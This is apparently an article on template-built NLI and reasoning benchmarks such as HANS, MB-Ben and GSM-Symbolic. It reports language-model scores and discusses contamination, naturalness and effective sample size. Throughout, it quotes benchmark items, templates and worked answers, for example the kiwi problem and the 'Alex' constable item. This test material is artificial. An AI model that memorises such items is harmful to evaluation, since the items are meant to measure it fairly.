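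Accuracy depended heavily on which examples were in the prompt. The researchers normally took them from subcases other than the one they were testing. When they dropped this rule, accuracy rose substantially with the number of examples, because a longer prompt was more likely to include solved items of the same construction. With two examples, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73% when both were entailments, which suggests that the model had been answering "non-entailment" too often. Adding more examples and shifting the threshold for choosing an answer raised accuracy to 78.6%.

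The next table averages the subcase scores for prompts with 32 examples, after a similar shift to offset the model's preference for one answer.

| HANS items | Entailed | Non-entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 64% | 98% |
| Subsequence | 84% | 61% |
| Constituent | 76% | 70% |

The model averaged 75% on the entailed half and 76% on the non-entailed half, while BERT had scored 97% and 12% after training on MNLI. The model's two scores are probably so close in part because of the shift. It got 98% of the subject-object swaps and 95% of the non-entailed passives right. None of the 100 BERT runs had scored above 4% on those passives. The model's lowest score was 26%, on NP/S sentences such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned".

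In a result the paper calls surprising, the model answered "entailment" for only 46% of the entailed conjunctions, such as "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" followed by "The secretaries saw the actors". But it gave that answer for under 1% of the non-entailed conjunctions, so it distinguished the two kinds well. It answered "entailment" too rarely when the hypothesis left out words from the middle of the premise. It did so too often when the hypothesis was an unbroken run of words from the premise, which the paper takes as a sign that it still relied partly on the heuristics.

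### What a prompted score measures

A prompted model may fail an item because it misreads the syntax, prefers one answer word, or applies a looser standard of entailment. The prompt's wording affects that standard. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, asked GPT-4o whether the hypothesis "logically follows" from the premise. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, asked models to choose between entailment, neutral and contradiction, which leaves the standard unspecified.

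Researchers can correct for a model's preference for one answer word over another by measuring that preference on text without useful content. Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.70 and "False" 0.30 when the premise and hypothesis are random words. For a real pair, it gives them 0.60 and 0.40. Dividing these by the random-word probabilities gives 0.86 for "True" and 1.33 for "False", so the corrected answer is "False", although "True" originally had the higher probability.

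Sun and colleagues tried two corrections of this general kind on HANS. When Qwen3-235B was given no examples, the more effective correction raised its accuracy only from 76.2% to 76.8%. A uniform preference for one answer therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of its errors.

### Scores since 2024

The table combines results from Sun and colleagues with those of Min, Yang and Wein. Neither paper reports that any of the models wrote out its reasoning before answering.

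| Model | MNLI, no examples | HANS, no examples | HANS, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 82% | 82% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.3% | 76.2% | 79.8% |
| Gemma3-27B | 82.6% | 73.7% | 76.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 72.8% | 65.5% | 69.9% |

GPT-4o was given five examples from the HANS training items, while the other models were given three from MNLI. For comparison, BERT fine-tuned on MNLI averaged 52% over ten runs by Min, Yang and Wein, the same score as in *UNMASK*.

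The language models are clearly better than BERT, but they still get between a fifth and a third of the items wrong. Disputed labels can explain only part of these errors, because the three subcases most open to dispute make up a tenth of HANS.

Neither paper splits these scores into the entailed and non-entailed halves. There also appear to be no published HANS scores for newer frontier models.

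For GPT-4o, another result gives a rough idea of the split. Min, Yang and Wein added an Abstract Meaning Representation of each sentence to the prompt, which is a graph of who does what to whom. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 82% to 87%, and it answered "no" 1,759 times more often. Let *x* be the increase in "no" answers on the non-entailed half, where "no" is right, and *y* the increase on the entailed half, where it is wrong. Then

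*x* + *y* = 1,759 and *x* − *y* = 0.05 × 30,000 = 1,500,

so *x* is about 1,630 and *y* about 130. Allowing for rounding in the two accuracies, *x* is at least 1,480. Without the graphs, GPT-4o must therefore have wrongly accepted at least a tenth of the non-entailed items. Its accuracy on that half was at most about 90%, and it can't have been much below 64%, because the overall score would then be less than 82% even with a perfect entailed half. GPT-4o was still making the kind of mistake that HANS targets, but far less often than BERT.

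The graphs reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on MNLI from 91% to 75%, so they didn't make it better at inference in general. Min, Yang and Wein conclude that the graphs exaggerate small differences in wording and push the model towards answering "no", which happens to help on HANS.

The closest evidence for a newer model comes from ordinary text. Sun and colleagues selected 3,000 MNLI pairs with more than 80% word overlap, 1,000 for each label, and counted GPT-5.1's answers. They did the same for pairs with less than 20% overlap.

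| Pairs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.1, high overlap | 43.1% | 21.4% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5.1, low overlap | 31.6% | 37.2% | 31.2% |

GPT-5.1 still answers "entailment" more often on pairs with higher overlap, but the difference is only 11 points. Some of that difference may not be due to the model, because neutral pairs with high overlap are rare in MNLI and their labels are more likely to be doubtful.

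### Can NLI tests still separate models?

Developers of large language models seldom report NLI scores. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Lost in Inference* whether NLI tests had become useless. They ran HANS and four other NLI tests on three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, and three Mistral models. All six were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Each question offered lettered answers, and the letter the model gave the highest probability counted as its choice.

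Without examples, the models did badly on HANS. One solved example helped considerably, and the benefit leveled off at around ten examples. With examples, larger models did clearly better than smaller ones, so researchers could still use HANS to distinguish them.

HANS was less useful for following a model's progress during training. Madaan and colleagues trained two models on 2 trillion tokens and tested them as training progressed. The smaller model, with 8 billion weights, never rose above chance on HANS. They also measured how steadily accuracy increased, on a scale where 1 means it never fell. On this scale, the larger model, with 70 billion weights, scored 0.57 on HANS and 0.77 on MNLI.

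They also looked at 40 MNLI items that the largest Llama model got wrong, and found some ambiguity in every one. In one item, the premise is that "you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The official label is contradiction, but the model chose neutral, as did 31 of 100 people. At this level of accuracy, a better MNLI score may only mean closer agreement with the original annotators. Ambiguity does not explain errors on subject-object swaps in HANS, where the correct label is clear.

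### Training on model-written pairs

Developers increasingly train language models on text from other language models. If the generated text follows a shortcut more closely than human writing does, a model trained on it could rely more on that shortcut. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested this with Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned one copy on MNLI to classify sentence pairs and another to write new ones. They then trained the classifier further on up to 73,080 of the new pairs, expecting its MNLI accuracy to rise and its HANS accuracy to fall.

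They repeated this with six classifiers that had started with different amounts of MNLI data, from none to nearly the whole training set. The expected pattern appeared only in the classifier that had started with 20,000 pairs. The classifier that had started with the most MNLI data also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with the amount of generated data. In most settings, adding more MNLI pairs raised HANS accuracy more, or lowered it less, than adding generated pairs.

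Full word overlap was more common in the generated pairs than in MNLI but only a slightly better clue to entailment, which helps to explain the weak effect. The hypothesis used only words from the premise in 1.5% of the generated pairs, compared with 0.6% of MNLI pairs. Of the pairs with full overlap, 92% were entailments in the generated data and 90% in MNLI.

Zhang and Pavlick also built a deliberately biased set, in which every entailed pair had full overlap and no other pair did. Training on it drove accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap items towards zero. Generated data can therefore strengthen the heuristic, but an unfiltered sample from this generator wasn't biased enough to do so consistently.

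### A template set with five cues at once

HANS tests overlap cues on their own. Sun and colleagues suspected that current models can resist one misleading cue but not several that point to the same answer. Their Multi-Bias Benchmark, MB-Ben, combines five features that had each gone with extra "entailment" answers from GPT-5.1:

- The hypothesis is more than five words shorter than the premise.
- One of the sentences contains a word such as "might" or "probably".
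- More than 80% of the words overlap.
- The sentences have similar meanings, according to an automatic measure called BERTScore.
- The hypothesis refers to a man, and the premise gives an occupation in which men are the majority.

The templates come in pairs. In this one, N1 is a name, P1 is an occupation, S1 is a speculative word, and V1 and V2 are verb phrases.

| Label | Premise | Hypothesis |
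|---|---|---|
| Neutral | N1 is a P1, V1. | He S1 V2. |
| Entailment or contradiction | N1 is a P1. He V1. | He S1 V2. |

The other three pairs differ only in how they state the occupation, for example with "works as a". The word lists contain 30 unisex names, 87 occupations and six speculative words. GPT-4o wrote the verb phrases in matched pairs, 100 that make the hypothesis follow and 100 that make it false. Three of the researchers checked every pair. A program then filled the templates and kept only items with all five cues, which gave 6,000 items with equal numbers of each label. Another 6,000 items have three of the five cues, chosen at random.

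Sun and colleagues tested four models with and without a reasoning step before the answer.

| Model | Three cues, no reasoning | Three cues, reasoning | Five cues, no reasoning | Five cues, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 59.1% | 71.4% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

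Elsewhere, the paper reports 68.6% for Qwen3-235B with three cues and no reasoning, so reasoning may help that model much less than it appears to in the table.

Sun and colleagues describe accuracy as falling rapidly from HANS to three cues and then to five. But a guesser gets 50% on HANS and only 33% on MB-Ben. To compare them fairly, take the share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score that a model covers:

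(accuracy − guessing) / (100% − guessing).

The following figures use the scores without reasoning or examples from the paper's main comparison.

| Model | HANS | Three cues | Five cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 52% | 53% | 30% |
| Gemma3-27B | 47% | 58% | 20% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 31% | 24% | 1% |

On this scale, scores do not fall consistently from HANS to the three-cue set. They do fall from the three-cue set to the five-cue set, but those two sets differ in more than the number of cues.

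### Does "he" follow from "Alex"?

In one item, the premise is about Alex, who is "recognized as a constable" and patrols the city every day to document its architecture and roads. The hypothesis is "He probably patrols the entire city to document notable architectural features." Sun and colleagues label the pair neutral because a constable can be a woman.

That is defensible by the strict standard. If Alex is a woman who patrols the city, the premise is true, but "he patrols the city" isn't true of her. The neutral items depend entirely on the pronoun's gender, because their verb phrases come from the entailment list and the activity itself therefore always follows from the premise.

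The case for "entailment" is that "he" has to refer to somebody, and Alex is the only person available. A reader who assumes both sentences are about the same person, as SNLI's labellers did, will conclude that Alex is a man and then judge what the hypothesis says about him. Linguists would call his sex a presupposition, something the speaker takes for granted rather than asserts. Many careful readers would probably answer "entailment" without relying on any stereotype about constables.

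A model that always reads "he" as Alex but makes no other mistakes gets every neutral item wrong and scores 66.7% on the five-cue set. All four models scored a little below that, so the pronoun can't explain all their errors. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 63.4%, which means that even if it got every neutral item wrong, it also failed at least about 5% of the non-neutral items. GPT-5.1 failed at least 14% of them. Sun and colleagues also report higher error rates for contradictions than for entailments, which fits a bias towards "entailment".

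The pronoun may also explain part of the drop in scores from three cues to five. If all combinations of three cues are equally common, only six in ten three-cue items include the gender cue. If the neutral label depends on "he" only in those items, a model that reads the pronoun as just described could score 80% on the three-cue set and 13 points lower on the five-cue set, without being any more susceptible to shortcuts. GPT-5.1 actually lost 31 points and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 19. The 13-point estimate is rough because the paper doesn't explain what makes an item neutral when the gender cue is absent.

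Reasoning improved GPT-5.1's score by 17 points with three cues but by only one point with five. If the model had just missed the possibility that Alex was a woman, reasoning should have helped correct the error. The small gain on the five-cue set is therefore easier to explain as a settled interpretation than as an oversight.

But stereotypes do affect GPT-5.1. In another test, Sun and colleagues used pairs in which the premise names an occupation and the hypothesis refers to a man. The pairs were split equally among the three labels, but GPT-5.1 answered "neutral" for only 6%. With occupations that men mostly hold, it answered "entailment" for 59% and "contradiction" for 35%. With occupations that women mostly hold, it answered "entailment" for 36% and "contradiction" for 58%. If GPT-5.1 were only assuming that both sentences were about the same person, changing the occupation would not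 shift its answers this much. MB-Ben includes only occupations that men mostly hold, so it can't distinguish the effect of the stereotype from that of this assumption.

The speculative word "must" causes a further problem. "Morgan builds furniture" doesn't entail "He must build furniture" if "must" means he is obliged to, yet the template labels such pairs as entailment. If the program uses the six speculative words equally often, this affects about a sixth of the entailed items.

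Sun and colleagues report no human baseline, which would show how many people share these readings. The three researchers who checked the verb phrases knew the intended labels. A simple further test would replace "he" with "Alex" in the hypothesis and, separately, ask the model whether Alex is a man. A model that answers "neutral" to that question but "entailment" to the original item can detect that the premise leaves Alex's sex open.

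### Contamination and fresh items

HANS has been public since 2019, along with its labels and generator, and many papers explain the right answer for each subcase. A language model may have been trained on all of this, and such contamination can raise its score without making it better at inference.

Madaan and colleagues looked for HANS in the training data of the two models they had built. They marked a test item as contaminated if enough of its tokens fell in eight-token sequences that also appeared in the training data. They found little or no contamination, and no sign that it had inflated the scores.

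This is only weak reassurance about other models, because companies use different training data and the method suits longer texts better. "The senators mentioned the artist" has only five words, so a sequence of eight tokens would normally have to run from the premise into the hypothesis, and would match only if the training data arranged the two sentences in the same way. The search also can't detect whether a model has learned from a paper that sentences with "near the actor" are a trap.

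New items from the HANS generator would help only a little against memorisation, because each of the thirty patterns keeps its old answer. Arithmetic templates protect better, because new numbers change the answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turns 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular public set of school mathematics problems, into templates. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. If the template changes the prices to $0.80 and $0.40, the same steps give $28, and a model that has memorised "31" is wrong.

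Each template specifies which names and numbers can vary, what values they can take, and conditions such as divisibility that keep the answer a whole number where it should be one. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked that each template still produced the original answer with the original numbers, and read ten generated questions per template. They also reviewed any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. The 50 versions of each of the 100 questions made 50 parallel tests of 100 questions each.

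They gave these tests to 25 models, with eight worked examples in each prompt. Of these, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, often by more than one standard deviation. Contamination would explain this, but so would the original questions being slightly easier by chance, since all the models answered the same 100. Changing only the names had little effect on average accuracy, while changing the numbers reduced it more. Accuracy hardly fell for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B.

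Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasise how much each model's score varied across the 50 tests. The gap between the best and worst scores was over 12 points for Gemma2-9B and around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, but chance alone produces gaps of this size. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores typically differ by about 18 points. The variation therefore doesn't show that the models' average scores are unreliable, though it does show that the models failed some versions of a question and solved others, which a person who understood the method would rarely do.

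Templates also let researchers make a question harder in controlled steps. If the price of the call falls again, to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, the 60-minute call costs $24. A 25% discount on bills over $10 brings it to $18. With each added clause, accuracy fell and varied more between versions.

Accuracy fell most when a problem included a clause that should make no difference to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five and answered 185. Such clauses lowered every model's accuracy, by over 65% for Phi-3-mini. Including eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt usually didn't help.

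Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. The explanation that complicates MB-Ben could also apply to the kiwi problem, since school problems rarely mention a number that the solver should ignore. But it's hard to find a sensible reading in which small kiwis don't count, so the label is much more reliable than one that depends on "he". The strongest models in the study, GPT-4o and o1-preview, date from 2024, so the study's scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

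## What control costs in naturalness

Templates give researchers control over the words and structures in a test, but Belinkov and Glass point out that this comes at the expense of how natural the examples are. Naturalness has at least four parts:

- Grammaticality: whether a sentence follows the rules of the language.
- Plausibility: whether the situation it describes makes sense.
- Variety: how many different words and structures the whole test contains.
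- Frequency: how often people write or say such sentences.

The HANS premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" is grammatical and describes a plausible event. It sounds odd because people rarely describe one person as "by" another. They would more often say "the lawyer standing next to the actor". The table gives informal judgements of this premise and four others from HANS.

| Premise | Grammatical | Plausible | Frequent in real use |
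|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a construction |
| The tourists said that the actor called the banker. | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a construction |
| The lawyer by the actor ran. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The senators paid in the office danced. | Yes | Barely | No, most writers would add "who were" |
| Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | Yes | Yes | No, most writers would add a comma |

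HANS is weakest on variety. Most of its sentences draw on the same 16 nouns and 24 verbs, and the templates that McCoy and colleagues published contain no personal pronouns. Their vocabulary controls ensure that each sentence describes a possible event, but not necessarily one that anyone would have reason to mention.

Unusual events may reduce a sentence's naturalness less than unusual phrasing does. In *Generating event descriptions under syntactic and semantic constraints*, a 2024 paper, people rated hand-written sentences for naturalness. Sentences about typical events scored highest, and natural sentences about less typical events scored only slightly lower. Sentences that the researchers made unnatural on purpose scored far lower. If the same is true of HANS, its unusual events involving senators and bankers reduce its naturalness less than phrases like "the lawyer by the actor" do.

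Adding variety to generated language is difficult. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) gives examples from systems that people control with ordinary language. BabyAI, a set of generated instructions for a simulated agent, has a vocabulary of a few dozen words and restricts connectors such as "and" and "then" to keep the instructions readable. Another generated dataset joins so many phrases with "and" that some of its questions are hard to understand. In a third, a customer booking a restaurant table changes the party size, the city, the cuisine and the price range in four consecutive turns.

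de Vries and colleagues conclude that results on such data may not reflect progress on useful systems. Their examples make this concern reasonable, but they don't measure how much the artificial language affects the results.

In *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities*, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2024) measured the difference between generated and human-written text. They compared template-generated football reports with reports of American football matches from DROP, a reading comprehension dataset with crowdsourced questions.

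| Measure | Generated | Written by people | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in meaning of neighbouring sentences | 0.58 | 0.67 | Higher |
| Distinct words divided by all words | 0.72 | 0.66 | Lower |
| Verb overlap between neighbouring sentences | 0.17 | 0.24 | Lower |
| Pronouns divided by nouns | 0.07 | 0.05 | Lower |
| Average word overlap between two passages | 0.22 | 0.16 | Lower |

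The human-written reports did better on four of the five measures, but Schlegel and colleagues found the gaps surprisingly small for such a simple generator. They conclude that the generated text can compete with crowdsourced data on naturalness and word variety.

This is too generous a conclusion about naturalness overall. The first four measures come from research on essay quality, and Schlegel and colleagues did not ask people to rate the passages. None of the measures counts sentence structures or checks whether a passage makes sense. The human-written reports also include background that the generator does not produce, such as a team returning home after a win.

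### The objection that HANS is too strange to matter

A critic of HANS could argue as follows:

1. Models fail on HANS because its sentences are strange.
2. Real text rarely contains such sentences.
3. The failures therefore matter little in practice.

Strangeness does not explain the failures on subject-object swaps. "The senators mentioned the artist" is an ordinary English sentence, yet BERT averaged only 19% accuracy on these items over 100 training runs. Three linguists agreed with 97% of the official labels, so people can understand most of the odder sentences too. Strangeness could still cause the models' errors on those sentences, because a sentence that people understand may be unlike anything in a model's training data.

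A better test compares a model's answers on two equally artificial texts, only one of which contains the difficulty. Schlegel and colleagues used such pairs. One passage might contain "She scored a goal from 25 metres away" and the other "She almost scored a goal from 25 metres away". The question is the same, but the correct answer changes because the second shot missed. Their measure, DICE, ignores passages that the model couldn't handle even before the change:

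DICE = (pairs with both versions right) / (pairs with the original version right).

RoBERTa, trained on a standard reading comprehension dataset, answered the changed version correctly in 11% of the cases where it had answered the original correctly. The two versions come from the same templates and differ by a word or two, so unfamiliar vocabulary or style explains little of these failures.

HANS doesn't allow such a clean comparison, because a model that always answers "entailment" gets every entailed item right. But a test's author can still choose familiar words. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) uses test sets built separately for each training corpus, with words of comparable frequency, so a model's failure is less likely to come from a rare word.

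Real text rarely contains sentences like "The lawyer by the actor ran", but it often contains other constructions found in HANS, such as reported speech and conditionals. For example, one MNLI premise mentions a column "arguing that liberal education reform has been an unmitigated failure". The hypothesis copies the clause after "that" word for word, but the premise does not entail it.

Only about one MNLI training pair in 1,500 has full word overlap without entailment. But this reflects what crowd workers chose to write, and other uses of NLI may produce many more such pairs. For example, a program that checks summaries against the original articles would often compare sentences that share most of their words.

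Even if one in 1,500 were the right figure, the failures could matter. BERT gets about 16% of MNLI wrong, so if it got all these pairs wrong, they would make up about one in 240 of its errors. To do as much total harm as the rest, each would have to be about 240 times as harmful as an average error. That is unlikely in a program that sorts film reviews, but may be possible in one that reads medical notes. "If the scan shows a tumour, the patient needs surgery" does not entail "The patient needs surgery", and acting as if it did could have very serious consequences.

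HANS is meant to detect shortcuts, not to estimate average accuracy. Naik and colleagues described their stress tests as going "beyond normal operational capacity", and Belinkov and Glass say that whether a model should do well on such cases depends on the researcher's goals. The objection that HANS sentences are unnatural is therefore strong when a HANS score is used to forecast errors in use, but weak when it is used to study how a model decides.

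### Comparing template items with natural ones

Rajaee and colleagues' experiment with SNLI is the closest check of HANS against more natural text. Full word overlap led BERT to the wrong label about as often as it had on HANS. People wrote the SNLI sentences, so this mistake isn't limited to sentences generated from templates.

Tur, Kamath and Reddy (2025), in *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences*, used both template sentences and sentences from news text to study word order. English speakers tend to put long phrases last. They may say "I met at the park the tall man selling water to marathon runners", but not "I met at the park the man". To test whether language models have the same preference, Tur and colleagues subtracted the log probability of the reordered sentence from that of the usual one. They tested four constructions, using 398,552 template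 sentences and 698 from a news corpus.

On the template sentences, the relative length of the phrases clearly affected the models' preferences, although the effect often levelled off. Tur and colleagues describe similar but noisier trends in the news sentences for three of the four constructions, with only partial agreement for one of them. Some noise is unavoidable with so few sentences, and they also attribute it to the specialised content of financial news. The template results seem broadly right, but Tur and colleagues don't quantify the agreement.

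Research on social bias is less encouraging. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) tested seven models for stereotypes about gender and occupation. In one of three short tests, the models had to say who "he" was in sentences like "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". In three more realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for English learners.

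The least biased model on the short tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks only as often as chance would predict. Seven models are too few to rule out a modest relationship. Results on one realistic task also mostly failed to predict results on the others, so replacing an artificial test with a single realistic one would not solve the problem.

*Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, a 2022 paper, found more gender bias with template prompts than with natural ones. The natural sentences averaged 16 words, while sentences in earlier work had about five. The paper suggests that a model relies on its default associations when a short sentence provides little context.

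### The effect of rewording a template

If a template measures a general property of a model, rewording it without changing its meaning should make little difference to the measurement. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested this with RoBERTa on four tasks. They reworded published templates by hand, for example by changing the tense or making an active sentence passive, and had experts review the new versions.

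For sentiment analysis, they wrote 40 variants of seven templates and checked whether RoBERTa gave significantly more positive scores to sentences about men or women. Thirteen variants changed the conclusion. In nine of these, a significant difference in favour of men disappeared, in three a new one appeared, and in only one did the direction reverse. The count of thirteen somewhat overstates the instability, since a small change can make a result near the threshold lose significance.

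Their NLI result is harder to dismiss. The original template pairs a premise such as "A doctor bought a car" with a hypothesis such as "A woman bought a car". The correct label is always neutral, because the premise does not reveal the doctor's sex. The difference between female and male words in the share of "neutral" answers was −11.4 percentage points on this template and +17.5 points when both sentences were in the passive. The template can be filled in about two million ways, so the change of sign can't be due to a small number of items.

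*Seeing Is Locating*, a 2026 paper, ran a similar check on two current models asked to rate places on qualities such as the intelligence of their residents. It tested whether the models seemed unbiased only under the original wording, which would suggest that their developers had trained them on that wording, and found no sign of this. But when it reversed the rating scale, GPT-6 Luna's refusals to rate intelligence rose from 10% to 61% for places identified by coordinates. Wording can therefore affect how a model responds even when it doesn't change the measured bias.

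### Why 1,000 items may count as only five

A model tends to get many items from the same template right or wrong together, which is why BERT's HANS scores varied so much between training runs. Because these items are not independent observations, even a large number of them provides limited evidence about a construction.

The effective number of items is the number of independent items that would give an equally precise average. Let σ² be the variance of the outcome on one item, *m* the number of items per template, and *r* the correlation between outcomes on two items from the same template. The items are independent when *r* is 0, and when *r* is 1 the model gets all the items from a template right or all of them wrong.

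The variance of the average for one template is

[*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)*r*σ²] / *m*² = (σ² / *m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

The first term in the brackets on the left comes from the separate items, and the second from the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of different items. With *n* items spread evenly over several unrelated templates, the variance of the overall average is (σ² / *n*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]. Independent items would give σ² divided by their number, so

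effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

For 1,000 items from one template and *r* = 0.2, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.2) = 1,000 / 200.8, or about 5. If the model's score is 50%, its standard error is about 22 points, compared with 1.6 points for 1,000 independent items.

The value 0.2 is only illustrative, and the true value depends on the model and the construction. With *r* = 0.01, the effective number would be 91. The spread of BERT's scores on subject-object swaps across the 100 training runs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, but that correlation describes differences between training runs of one model, so it can't simply be used as the similarity between items from a template.

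Adding more fillings soon stops helping, because as *m* grows, the effective number for one template approaches a limit of 1/*r*, which is 5 when *r* = 0.2. This matters for the design of other tests. *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022) presents HolisticBias, a test of social bias that fills 26 templates with every possible combination of its terms to make 460,000 prompts. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tests for errors of judgement with 20 to 40 hand-written scenarios for each kind of error and 25 versions of each scenario. The table assumes 30 scenarios and *r* = 0.2 throughout.

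| Test | Templates | Items | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HANS subcase, treated as one template | 1 | 1,000 | 5 |
| All of HANS, treated as thirty templates | 30 | 30,000 | 149 |
| NLI template in Seshadri and colleagues | 1 | About 2,000,000 | 5 |
| HolisticBias | 26 | 460,000 | 130 |
| One kind of error in *The Bias is in the Details* | 30 | 750 | 129 |

Under these assumptions, 750 items from 30 templates are about as informative as 460,000 items from 26. HolisticBias still needs its many fillings to cover a wide range of terms for groups of people. But for testing how a model handles a construction in general, writing more templates is more useful than generating more items.

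The calculation applies only to conclusions that go beyond the templates. For a claim about one HANS pattern filled from its own word lists, 1,000 items are plenty. The calculation also assumes that the templates are a random sample of the ways to express a construction, but McCoy and colleagues chose theirs deliberately.

### Other ways to build a test

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses |
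|---|---|---|
| Finding examples in real text | Real wording, variety and frequency | Control over the rest of the sentence, and enough examples of rare constructions |
| Transforming corpus sentences | Real vocabulary, and a comparison with the original | Constructions that simple edits can't produce, and sometimes plausibility |
| Having experts edit texts | Natural context, and control over what changes | Size and low cost |
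| Asking crowd workers for questions that defeat a model | Human wording and difficulty | A representative range of questions |
| Asking a language model to write items | Fluent text at low cost | Certainty about labels, and often difficulty |

Researchers who rely on real sentences may need a great deal of text. *UrBLiMP*, a 2025 paper, set out to build Urdu sentence pairs from a collection of 7,854 parsed sentences, but these included too few examples of the required constructions, so its researchers also had to search a corpus of about 735 million tokens.

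Real sentences also contain features that the test's author didn't choose. *BLiMPPI* (2026) covers polarity items, such as "any" and "ever", which usually need a negative or similar context. Some of its sentences contain more than one polarity item, so the researchers had to check whether this affected accuracy. Many of the sentences come from newspapers, and some of the tested models weren't trained on newspaper text, which may also have affected the results.

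Automatic edits can turn corpus sentences into large tests, but usually for a narrow range of constructions. *TatBLiMP* (2026) describes the choice between methods as a trade-off among scale, coverage and quality. Its example is MultiBLiMP, which covers 101 languages but tests only agreement.

Experts can isolate a difference by editing a natural passage. This produces a contrast set, a group of slightly different items with different correct answers. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) describe a passage from CondaQA, a reading test about negation. In the passage, a man loses nearly all his possessions except a guitar and a car. An edited version puts the guitar among the things he lost. A model has to say correctly, for each version, whether he could still use his guitar.

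Contrast sets make it harder to succeed with a shortcut, because a model gets credit only if it answers every question in a group correctly. OpenAI's o3-mini answered 72.4% of the original CondaQA questions correctly but only 45.9% of the groups. People scored 91.9% and 81.6% on the same two measures.

Hand-made tests tend to be small because expert work is expensive. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a test of Romanian grammar, has only about ten hand-written pairs for each construction. Its small size allowed at least 50 native speakers to judge every item, whereas people checked only a small sample of the original English BLiMP.

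Adversarial crowdsourcing produces harder items by asking workers to write questions that a model can't answer. De Vries and colleagues describe how this can lead researchers away from real needs. One dataset of questions about images was partly inspired by the needs of blind people, but its creators asked sighted workers to "stump this smart robot", and questions that do so aren't necessarily ones a blind person would ask. The resulting test may also depend on which model the workers had to beat.

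Language models can write varied sentences far more cheaply than people can. Gill and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to write new versions of CondaQA and DROP. After they had worked extensively on the prompts, 73% of the sampled CondaQA questions and 89% of the sampled DROP questions followed the original guidelines. Researchers often preferred the generated questions and edits to the human-written ones, probably because the generated ones were simpler and followed the guidelines more closely.

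But the generated tests were easier. Five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated DROP questions than on the original ones. Some of this gap may be because Gill and colleagues removed generated questions on which people disagreed, some of which may have been hard but valid.

Llama-3.3-70B ranked first among the five models on complete groups from the original CondaQA and last on generated groups. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't reliably replace human-written ones, even for ranking models. But the reported percentages suggest samples of only 43 original and 44 generated groups, so chance could explain much of the change in rank. The evidence that generated items are easier is stronger.

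Researchers can also combine methods. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.1 wrote the templates, and its sentences were more varied than those of the other models tested, which often repeated themselves. *Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026) combines natural data, manual work by linguists and automatic generation, and argues that this preserves variety and naturalness better than automatic generation alone. It acknowledges that the method is slow and depends on experts, so the method loses much of the saving in time and labor that makes templates attractive.
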